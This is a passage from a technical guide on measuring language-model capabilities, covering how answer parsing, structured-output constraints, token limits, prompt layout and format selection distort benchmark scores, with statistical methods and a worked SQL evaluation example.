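Much of the gap between 76.7% and 12.1% could be due to luck rather than to knowledge that the model can use in only some forms. A model that guessed independently every time would solve 50% of the true-or-false items and 16% of the four-option ones, and so would solve 58% of the questions in at least one of these forms. Fill-in-the-blank items are harder to guess, and the model solved about half of the questions it got right in that form in every other form too. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the rewriting, since human checkers judged that about 8% of rewrites had not preserved the answer.

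The training results are more convincing. Training on multiple-choice questions alone raised the multiple-choice score by more than five points but did not change the share of questions solved in all four forms. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice score would have overestimated the improvement. Model size also mattered. Without this training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four forms, more than the smaller model did after full training.

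### Free text and the parser

A model that writes freely can reason before it answers, but a program then has to find the answer in the reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three rules to score the same set of Qwen3-8B replies to GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%. Taking the number after "####", the marker in GSM8K's own solutions, gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, because the last number in a reply can match the right answer by accident.

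### The dispute over fixed structures

Developers use fixed structures partly to avoid this parsing problem. An evaluator can request JSON in the prompt or use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required structure. The dispute is about reasoning tasks with short answers, where the escaping that complicates code in JSON hardly matters.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49.3% when it also specified the fields. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, every GPT-3.5 reply in OpenAI's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer before working through the problem. On classification tasks, which need less reasoning, JSON mode did about as well as free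 text or better.

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors don't generally explain the losses, and several models lost accuracy with almost no such errors. Claude 3 Haiku is probably an exception. They report that 60% of its JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, and its score on that test fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software. One recorded prompt for JSON mode included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts to show the structure and tested Llama 3 8B again. The model scored 77% without constraints and 78% with them on GSM8K, and 73% and 77% on the last-letter task. With only 150 last-letter questions, a four-point difference doesn't show that structure helps. But Tam and colleagues'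 chart showed a JSON-mode score below 10%, and the new result makes it very unlikely that JSON itself caused that low score.

Kurt also found a problem with the free-text results, for which Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the answers. On one file of saved replies, the score was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a longer set of handwritten patterns. A comparison between free text and JSON therefore depends on how much variation in the replies each extraction method accepts.

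Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, they tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, with four output formats, and tried to recover the answer even when a reply didn't parse. Averaged over six open models on the three reasoning tests, accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss came with the request. Structured replies were usually shorter, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss.

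Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for structured output. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of a solution. The output was valid XML, so checking only its structure would have missed the fault.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint can't lower the score under certain conditions. Blocking tokens and rescaling the rest changes the probability of the correct answer y\* to

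P_C(y\*) = P(y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, which is never above 1. If a model gives the right answer in the required form 60% of the time, and the constraint removes a 10% chance of a wrong opening bracket, that rises to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay fixed, that the constraint allows the correct answer, and that a right answer in any other form is scored as wrong. A more lenient scorer might have accepted some of those answers, and constraining the reasoning can still hurt performance. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same, which is consistent with the proof.

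The decoder's share of the performance loss is still in dispute. Verma attributes the loss to the decoder rather than the request. In the blog post *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Google's Gemini did about as well overall with structured output as with free text, but on a test of tracking swapped objects it scored 97% in free text and 86% with a constrained schema. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer seems safest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do this in a single reply by switching the constraint on when the model writes a trigger token.

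### Answers cut off by a token limit

Test software usually stops a reply after a fixed number of tokens. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of replies finished but 51.6% were scored as correct, so at least a tenth of the replies contained a readable answer before they were cut off. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score by excluding the cut-off replies. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode at the same limit, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and accuracy was 8.4%.

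A short limit can create a format gap, because chat-style replies often begin with an introduction. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, were checking an earlier claim that irrelevant documents in a prompt help models answer questions. Their prompt always included a document with the answer. It asked for at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document had the answer. The table gives accuracy with no irrelevant documents and with 14:

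| Set-up | Llama 2, none | Llama 2, 14 | Llama 3, none | Llama 3, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 15-token limit | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat template, 15-token limit | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Chat template, 100-token limit | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| The same, without the five-token and NO-RES instructions | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

With no irrelevant documents, adding the template lowered Llama 2's score by 52 points. Replies cut off by the length limit made up 53.6% of its wrong answers in that setting and 68.8% with 14 documents. Many stopped after an opening such as "Here is the answer for doc". Raising the limit to 100 tokens recovered most of the loss. At the higher limit, 51.7% of the remaining wrong answers contained "NO-RES", and the score rose again when the researchers removed the instruction to use that reply. They tested the plain-text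 prompt only with the shorter limit, so the gap between the two formats at 100 tokens is unknown.

Llama 3 had the opposite problem. In plain text with no irrelevant documents, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholders such as a row of underscores, much like GPT-3's blanks on the translation task. The template largely fixed this. Under the final set-up, irrelevant documents no longer helped either model, so the original finding had apparently come from a test that was unfair to the shortest prompts.

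### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, gives a way to measure how much of a score change comes from cut-off answers. Let *fin* be the share of replies that finish within the token limit and *rel* the share of finished replies that are right. The score is fin × rel, and a change from condition 1 to condition 2 splits exactly into

finishing = (fin₂ − fin₁) × rel₂

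reliability = fin₁ × (rel₂ − rel₁)

Yang compares models before and after reinforcement learning, so a third term, reach, covers problems that only one of them can solve:

reach = (1/n) [ Σ_{q∈U₁} s₂(q) − Σ_{q∈U₂} s₁(q) ]

Here n is the number of problems, and U₁ is the set of problems on which model 1 finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong. U₂ is the corresponding set for model 2, and s(q) is a model's success rate on problem q. Yang computes the finishing and reliability parts on the problems outside U₁, so that the three parts add up to the total change.

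Take 100 problems, ten of which are in U₁. Suppose that model 2's success rates on those ten add up to 1, and that model 1 never solves a problem in U₂. On the other 90, the share of finished replies rises from 50% to 90%, and the share of those that are right rises from 80% to 85%. The score goes from 36.0% to 69.85%, and the parts are

finishing = 0.9 × 0.40 × 0.85 = 30.6 points

reliability = 0.9 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.25 points

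reach = 1 / 100 = 1 point

Almost all of this improvement comes from the model finishing in time more often. The exact split depends on the convention for counting the part of the gain that requires both changes. The formula counts it toward finishing. Counting it toward reliability instead would give 28.8 points for finishing and 4.05 for reliability.

Yang applied the split to 20 released reasoning models and the starting models they were trained from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68% at that limit. The starting models scored 80% when Yang raised their limit to 64,000. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain from training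 was in reliability.

The same split can compare one model under two formats if "finished" is replaced by "gave an answer that the scorer could read". When Westerhoff and colleagues supplied the start of Qwen3-8B's templated replies, the share with a boxed answer rose from 8.8% to 100% and the score from 5.1% to 31.6%. The readable-answer term is 0.912 × 31.6, or 28.8 points, and the reliability term is −2.3 points. The reliability term may be negative because the few questions with boxed answers before were easy, rather than because the model reasoned worse. Comparing accuracy only on questions with readable answers under both formats would avoid this problem.

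### Telling a wrong answer from an unread one

An evaluator can do most of these checks on saved replies:

1. Count the replies that hit the token limit. If there are many, raise the limit until almost none do and the score stops rising. For a reasoning model, count the reasoning and the answer separately.
2. Count the replies in which the scorer found no answer, and report them separately from wrong answers.
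3. Score the same replies with a second parser or a model acting as judge, then read the ones on which the two disagree. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that pattern matching missed correct mathematics answers inside some kinds of markup, which made the formats look more harmful than they were.
4. Ask another model to put the unread replies into the required form. Tam and colleagues improved some JSON and YAML scores this way. Leaving the original question out of the request makes it harder for the second model to solve the problem itself.
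5. With letters, check how much probability the model gives to all the letters together. If the total is small, the model was about to write something else, and its most probable letter means little.
6. With letters or cloze scoring, let the model answer some of the failed questions in its own words. If it names the right option, the low score came at least partly from the way the evaluator collected the answers.
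7. Read some of the accepted replies as well, because a forgiving parser can give credit for a number or letter that the model never meant as its answer.

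## Small layout changes and how much scores vary

Moving a line break or removing a colon can change a model's score, even when the framing and the scoring rule stay the same. Suppose a model scores 66% with one document prompt and 60% with one chat prompt. If its scores with other document prompts for the same questions range from 55% to 71%, the six-point gap may come more from the two layouts than from the framing. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much scores vary within each framing before comparing the two.

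### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much scores vary with a prompt's layout. It changes only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and list labels, and keeps the wording and solved examples the same.

The tool treats a prompt as a series of fields, such as `Passage: <text>` and `Answer: <text>`. Each field has a label, a separator and a place for the text. A small grammar sets out what can vary:

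| Part of the layout | Some of the choices |
|---|---|
| Separator after a label | Colon, double colon, dash, line break |
| Join between fields | Space, comma, line break |
| Capitals in labels | As written, first letters only, all capitals, none |
| List items | 1, A, a, I or i, written as (A), A., A), [A] or `<A>` |

Extra rules keep the layouts natural. For example, a label and its text can't be on separate lines if the fields share a line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instructions change to match.

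Testing every layout on every question would be expensive, so FormatSpread searches under a fixed budget:

1. It draws a random sample of layouts from the grammar.
2. It gives each layout a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the task's original layout.
3. It draws one value from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that layout's distribution.
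4. It repeats this until half the budget is gone, then searches for the worst layout in the same way, starting from the results it already has.
5. It reports the highest and lowest accuracy. The difference between them is the *spread*.

This method is called Thompson sampling. After a layout has answered S of N questions correctly, its distribution is

Beta(α + S, β + N − S)

Sclar and colleagues set β to 5 and chose α so that the starting mean, α/(α + β), equals the original layout's accuracy. If that accuracy is 60%, α is 7.5. A layout that then gets 15 of 20 questions right has a mean of 22.5/32.5, or 69%. FormatSpread tests promising layouts more and soon stops testing poor ones. A full test of a task with 320 layouts and 2,500 questions takes 800,000 evaluations, and FormatSpread estimated the spread to within two points with 5% of them.

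The published results cover 53 classification tasks and models that are now old. With ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Scores still varied with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The largest spread for GPT-3.5 was 56 points.

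The medians for 10 and 320 layouts aren't comparable, because the spread can only grow as an evaluator tries more layouts. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 layouts, 4.1 with 30 and 5.8 with 320. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, so it is better for comparing studies.

### Layouts that suit one model and not another

Sclar and colleagues found little sign that some layouts are consistently better across models, so evaluators probably can't solve the problem by agreeing on one. When one layout beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was only 61%.

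*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets, and the same worst template on about 43%. With roughly six templates per dataset, two models would agree by chance about one time in six, so how well a template works on one model does carry over somewhat to others, but not enough to rely on.

Comparing models using the same layout can therefore put them in the wrong order. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the result by at least two points. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. The significance test doesn't protect against this because it covers variation in the questions, not the layout.

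Gradually improving a layout doesn't work well. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. A random sample of layouts shows the variation better than a few edits to a favourite prompt.

### One character between solved examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between solved examples. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, and put the examples and the question in one user message inside the chat template. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test:

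| Chat-tuned model | Lowest | Highest | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 65.0% | 25.0 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 45.6 | 8.8 |

(The paper's summary gives Qwen a spread of 23.5, but its full results include a lower score, for the dollar sign.)

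The largest spreads come from a few characters with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, but between 61% and 79% with the other 28 characters. Llama-3.1-8B did well with the line break and the exclamation mark, but scored below 44% with every other character. Few people would separate two exam questions with an ampersand and no line break, so the full spread probably overstates how much scores would vary among sensible layouts.

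The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, the four open models had spreads of only 1.8 to 10.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, the spread was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that named the character separating the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-70B's on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%. The sentence contains nothing about the questions' subjects, so the models must have had trouble parsing the structure of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gained only about three points on MMLU.

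The prompt was probably a poor fit for Llama-3.1-8B whichever character separated the examples. In the appendix, Su and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary chat data, and it then scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with each of the 30 characters. Even its lowest score was higher than Llama-3.1-8B's best, and the larger model is unlikely to know less.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring

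Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven chat-tuned models with 12 templates per benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, they first scored the four open models by the probability they gave each option. They then let the models write their answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

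With option probabilities, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to half a point. The order of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that two templates put the four open models in the same order:

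| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Written answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, the ordinary scorer could already recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. The correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with either that scorer or a judge, which suggests that a good parser can work as well as a judge.

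Hua and colleagues changed more than the scorer, however. Part of the improvement may come from letting the models reason before they answered.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. For each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's replies to 50 questions. On ARC-Challenge, the model answered 86% of the questions either correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. The share was 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Layout and wording affected many answers to hard questions, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

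This criticism applies to Su and colleagues' results. They seem to have scored the open models by option probabilities. For GPT-4o, they used a new search pattern to find the answers in its written replies, after the test software's original pattern had failed. They don't report how many replies the new pattern missed, so GPT-4o's 33% score with a question mark could be mostly a parsing failure.

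The scoring method also affected the results of FormatSpread, which either compared the probabilities of the valid answers or checked whether the output began with the right one. The second method gave median spreads of 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, compared with 7.5 for the first. Layouts with low scores often produced many replies that matched no valid answer. In one task, the better layout depended on the scoring method. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when Sclar and colleagues compared probabilities, but what appears to be the same change lowered it from 61% to 33% when they checked the written output.

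But Hua and colleagues tested only chat-tuned models, so their results don't show that a judge would remove the variation in base models such as LLaMA-2. A better scorer also wouldn't help when a model refuses to answer or answers a different question.

### Variation in newer models

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that strong reasoning models' scores barely varied between prompts. Eight models answered 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam under three chat prompts. One asked for the answer, one described an expert and a method for working through the options, and one allowed only a letter as the reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. These models reason before they reply, so they can still work out the answer when only a letter is allowed. But scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to raise them, and the test didn't include a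 document-style prompt.

Current models' scores vary more with layout when the prompt is very long. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) invented a world with 8,780 named entities and presented the same facts as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), plain text, prose or a table. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. Recall was nearly perfect in every layout until prompts reached about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst layouts.

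No layout was best throughout, and the best one for one model at one length could be the worst for another. Near their limits, models mostly failed by refusing to answer, and more forgiving scoring can't fix a refusal. Length may explain part of the difference between layouts, since layouts other than plain text used 22% to 37% more tokens for the same facts and would reach a model's limit sooner.

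Eliav also gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. By 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any layout. At 160, moving the rules between the system message and the user's message mattered at least as much as layout for four of the five models, but it helped two and hurt two. An evaluator who varies only the layout would miss this effect.

Scores also vary when the layout stays the same. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions. Four independent answers that each had a 97% chance of being right would all be right only 89% of the time, so some drop is expected. The test doesn't measure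 sensitivity to layout, because the related questions also differ in content and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. It does show that strong models can give different answers to the same easy question, so a small gap between layouts can arise by chance when each prompt is run only once.

### A framing effect in a small model

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show how much the placement of examples can matter when the scoring rule stays the same. They tested 15 small chat-tuned models on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, with four wordings and four orders of the answer options. Each model answered once with no examples and once with two solved examples before the question.

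Llama-3.2-3B averaged 88.5% accuracy without examples and 67.7% with them. The loss ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on the wording. When Li and Ni gave the same two examples as earlier turns in the conversation, its accuracy rose from 67% to 89%, while Falcon3-3B's barely changed.

When Li and Ni added the examples, 16 of 270 pairs of models changed order across four benchmarks, and 15 of those 16 pairs included Llama-3.2-3B. Averaging the two settings would have hidden 15 of the 16 reversals. A comparison of document and chat framing should therefore report results with and without examples separately.

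### Testing a difference between framings

Many comparisons of document and chat framing use only one layout for each, so layout could explain some of the difference in scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score differs by 38 points between the bare question and the R1 template, which is much larger than most layout effects. Scores on the two versions of BigCodeBench differ by up to about five points, which is not much larger than most layout effects, so these gaps alone are weak evidence about framing.

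A better test presents each of several layouts both as a document and as a message. The two versions should otherwise match in wording, labels, option order, examples and the amount of reasoning they allow. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit with five prompt variants, includes a "format change" that adds an instruction to think step by step on reasoning tasks. A gain from that variant could come from the reasoning rather than the layout.

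Both framings should use the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model answers 60 of 500 questions correctly only with the document prompt and 30 only with the chat prompt. The gap is six points, with a standard error of

√(60 + 30 − (60 − 30)²/500) / 500 = 1.9 points

With a different set of 500 questions for each prompt, and scores of 66% and 60%, the standard error would be 3.0 points.

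Here is an invented example with 500 questions and four matched pairs of layouts:

| Layout pair | Document | Chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 55% | 7 |
| B | 66% | 58% | 8 |
| C | 71% | 64% | 7 |
| D | 65% | 63% | 2 |
| Average | 66% | 60% | 6 |

Someone who picked one layout from each column without matching them could report anything from a two-point lead for chat (64% with C against 62% with A) to a 16-point lead for the document (71% with C against 55% with A). The full results allow a much better estimate. Following Li and Ni's method for comparing models, the evaluator first averages the gap over the K pairs for each question i:

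dᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ [ document correctᵢₖ − chat correctᵢₖ ]

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overall gap is the average of dᵢ over the N questions, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √N. If that standard deviation is 0.35, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is 2.9 to 9.1 points.

This interval shows how much the gap might vary with new questions and the same eight prompts. To test whether the gap would hold for new layouts, the evaluator has to treat the four gaps in the last column as the data. Their standard deviation is 2.7 points, so the standard error is 2.7/√4, or about 1.35. With only four pairs, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from 1.7 to 10.3 points. The document prompts still have a clear advantage. Without matching, the same eight scores would give an interval from about −1 to 13,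 which includes zero. Narrowing either of these layout intervals would take more layouts, because adding questions would barely help.

If the model samples its replies at random, the evaluator should also run each prompt several times and average the results. The evaluator should then compare the framings by their average scores over all the layouts, not by their best scores.

A useful check is to compare a framing with itself by splitting the document layouts into two halves and running the same test on them. Li and Ni did this with models, comparing each model's results on different halves of its prompts. A test that averaged results with and without examples and considered only variation between questions produced a false winner in 18.7% of cases. Requiring a clear result in the same direction in both settings cut this to 3.6%.

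The absence of a clear gap doesn't show that framing makes no difference. On a 77-question exam, one of Ku's small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63%, so the earlier difference was probably luck. Even with the larger set, Ku couldn't establish that this model's scores were within two points of each other, though the results did establish this for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An evaluator who wants to claim that framing doesn't matter should choose such a margin in advance and check that the whole interval falls inside it.

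## Choosing formats for a capability evaluation

No format is best for every model and task, so an evaluator has to decide which formats to try and which scores to report. The right choice depends on how the score will be used.

### Three purposes and three rules

Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should search for the format that scores highest and report that score. A company that wants to know what its users will get should test the format it deploys, even if another format scores higher. The test should use the product's own system message, template and token limit, and questions worded the way customers word them.

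Ranking models fairly is harder, because a single shared prompt can favor one of them. The evaluator can give every model the same varied set of formats and compare the averages, or spend the same effort looking for each model's best format and compare the best scores. The averages show which model does better under ordinary variation in prompts, while the best scores are better evidence of ability. Either way, the evaluator should use the same scoring rule for every model. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise tells evaluators to score all outputs alike but lets them adapt the prompt to the model when they want to measure capability.

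Mizrahi and colleagues proposed several ways to summarize a model's results across many prompts. One is the highest score across prompts, another is the average, and a third combines them:

saturation = 1 − (highest − average)

combined score = saturation × highest

It is better to publish a model's highest score and average separately, because the combined score can hide large differences between models. A model with a highest score of 0.80 and an average of 0.50 has a saturation of 0.70 and a combined score of 0.56. A model with a highest score of 0.59 and an average of 0.54 also gets 0.56, even though it is more dependable and the first model can do far more with the right prompt.

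Running a hundred prompts on every question is expensive. PromptEval, a method that Polo and colleagues published in 2024, runs only a sample of the possible pairs of prompt and question. In its simplest form, it then fits a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the quality of prompt k, written θₖ, and the difficulty of question i, written βᵢ:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ − βᵢ))

Each answer helps to estimate both its prompt's quality and its question's difficulty, so the method can estimate results for prompt-question pairs that nobody ran. Polo and colleagues estimated how scores varied across 100 templates on MMLU with about as much computation as two ordinary runs. NIST, the US government's standards institute, recommends a broader family of such statistical models for stating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, and illustrates them with results from 22 language models.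 The simple formula assumes that a good prompt is equally good for every question, which is doubtful for a broad test whose questions differ widely.

An average over formats also depends on which formats the evaluator wrote. Adding ten strange layouts would lower the average without any change in the model, so the formats should resemble the ones people use.

### How picking a winner inflates a score

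Suppose an evaluator tests 20 formats on 500 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with each format. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest measured score will therefore be about 54.2% on average, 4.2 points above the model's true accuracy.

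The inflation is usually smaller than this, because evaluators run all the formats on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help one format beat another. Only questions that the model gets right with one format and wrong with another can separate the two. If d is the share of such questions for a typical pair of equally good formats, the expected excess is roughly

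excess ≈ e_K × √(d / 2N)

Here N is the number of questions and e_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. At 50% accuracy, independent errors mean that d is 50%. The table compares that with a d of 20%, for 500 questions:

| Equally good formats tried | Excess, independent errors | Excess, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
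| 100 | 5.6 points | 3.5 points |

With only 100 questions, the figures for 20 formats rise to 9.3 and 5.9 points. The inflation is close to its worst when the formats are equally good. If one format is much better than the rest, it will usually score highest without luck, and its score will be only slightly inflated.

Trying more prompts in one format than in the other can make that format look better when it isn't. Someone who tries 20 document prompts and two chat prompts, all equally good, should expect the best document prompt to score 2.9 points higher than the best chat prompt if the errors are independent, or 1.8 points higher with 20% disagreement. Each format therefore needs the same number of candidate prompts.

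Evaluators can remove the inflation by choosing the format on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the format's expected score there is its true accuracy. The evaluator may still have picked a format that isn't the best, but that error makes the score too low, which is acceptable in a lower bound.

Choosing the format on separate questions leaves fewer for the final result. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the reported score, with no overlap. It adds that the absolute sizes matter more than the percentages. When the choice is among a few formats, the reported score probably needs a larger share. A quarter of 500 questions is 125, which gives a 95% interval of about nine points either way, larger than many differences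 between formats. When questions are scarce, the evaluator can choose a format on one half and report on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. The evaluator may choose a different format on each half, so the average describes the whole procedure of choosing and testing a format, not a single format.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has a chat-tuned model with open weights and 800 questions that each ask for an SQL query. A program runs each query and compares its result with the correct one. The evaluator mainly wants to find the most the model can do, but will also report its score in the deployed format and its average score across formats. The evaluator uses five randomly chosen questions for exploration, 295 for tuning and 500 for the final result.

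The evaluator first asks where the task occurs in training text. SQL queries, for example, appear in script files, forum threads, textbook exercises and sets of labelled questions and answers. The evaluator then collects a few real examples of each and notes what comes immediately before the query. If the developer publishes its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo, it is better to search that data than to guess where the task occurs.

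Next, the evaluator writes one layout for each kind of text. The script layout is:

```
CREATE TABLE orders (id INTEGER, customer TEXT, total REAL);

-- Customers whose orders add up to more than 100
SELECT
```

The document version is this string alone, with no space after the last word. The chat version puts the same text in a user message, inside the model's chat template. Using each of the four layouts in both versions gives eight candidate formats.

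The evaluator runs all eight on the five exploratory questions, prints the exact strings and reads every reply. One fault shows up at once. In the chat version of the script, the model begins its reply with "SELECT", and the software adds another "SELECT" in front, so no query runs. After fixing this, the evaluator tests every candidate on the 295 tuning questions and counts the replies that hit the token limit. The document version of the forum thread scores only 44%, because the model often writes a long explanation first and runs out of tokens. A higher limit brings it to 54%. The scores after both repairs are:

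| Layout | Document | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 58% | 60% |
| Forum thread | 54% | 52% |
| Textbook exercise | 50% | 53% |
| Plain labels | 52% | 55% |

The tuning set is also a better place than the exploratory set to compare the results with the developer's own scores, if any exist. A large shortfall may mean a broken template or a faulty copy of the model. The Network recommends doing this check on the exploratory set, but that set has only five questions, so the standard error can be as high as 22 points.

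The script is the best layout in both framings, so the evaluator concentrates on it. Adding three solved examples raises the score to 63% in the document version and 64% in the chat version. Giving the model room to reason before the query raises the scores to 66% and 71%. The evaluator then fine-tunes two copies of the model on the tuning questions, one in each framing, to see whether the framing still matters after training.

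Before opening the final 500 questions, the evaluator writes down which results to report and names the chat version as the main one. Each is then run once:

| Set-up | Tuning questions | Final questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed format (plain labels, chat) | 55% | 54% | 50–58% |
| Average of the eight repaired candidates | 54% | 53% | – |
| Best prompt found | 71% | 68% | 64–72% |
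| Fine-tuned, chat | – | 72% | 68–76% |
| Fine-tuned, document | – | 71% | 67–75% |

The best prompt scored three points lower on the new questions, probably because of some mixture of selection and chance. The two fine-tuned copies score almost the same, so framing is probably no longer the main limit on their scores.

The evaluator can report that the model solves about 54% of such questions as deployed, 68% with the best prompt found, and 72% after a little fine-tuning. The intervals account only for chance in the choice of questions, and an untested format might still do better. The report should give both the prompted and fine-tuned scores, because training on 295 correct queries could have taught the model some SQL.

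Finally, the evaluator publishes one complete string for each format, including special markers, spaces and line breaks, because a phrase like "zero-shot with chat template" isn't enough to rebuild the prompt. The evaluator also reports the discarded formats and their scores, because readers need to know how many candidates there were to judge the search. The Network also asks for the model version, the provider, the code version and the full logs. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance. For a format search, that would mean recording the candidates and the selection rule before seeing any scores.

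### What official and expert guidance asks for

Most official guidance on elicitation covers prompting in general and has little to say about format.

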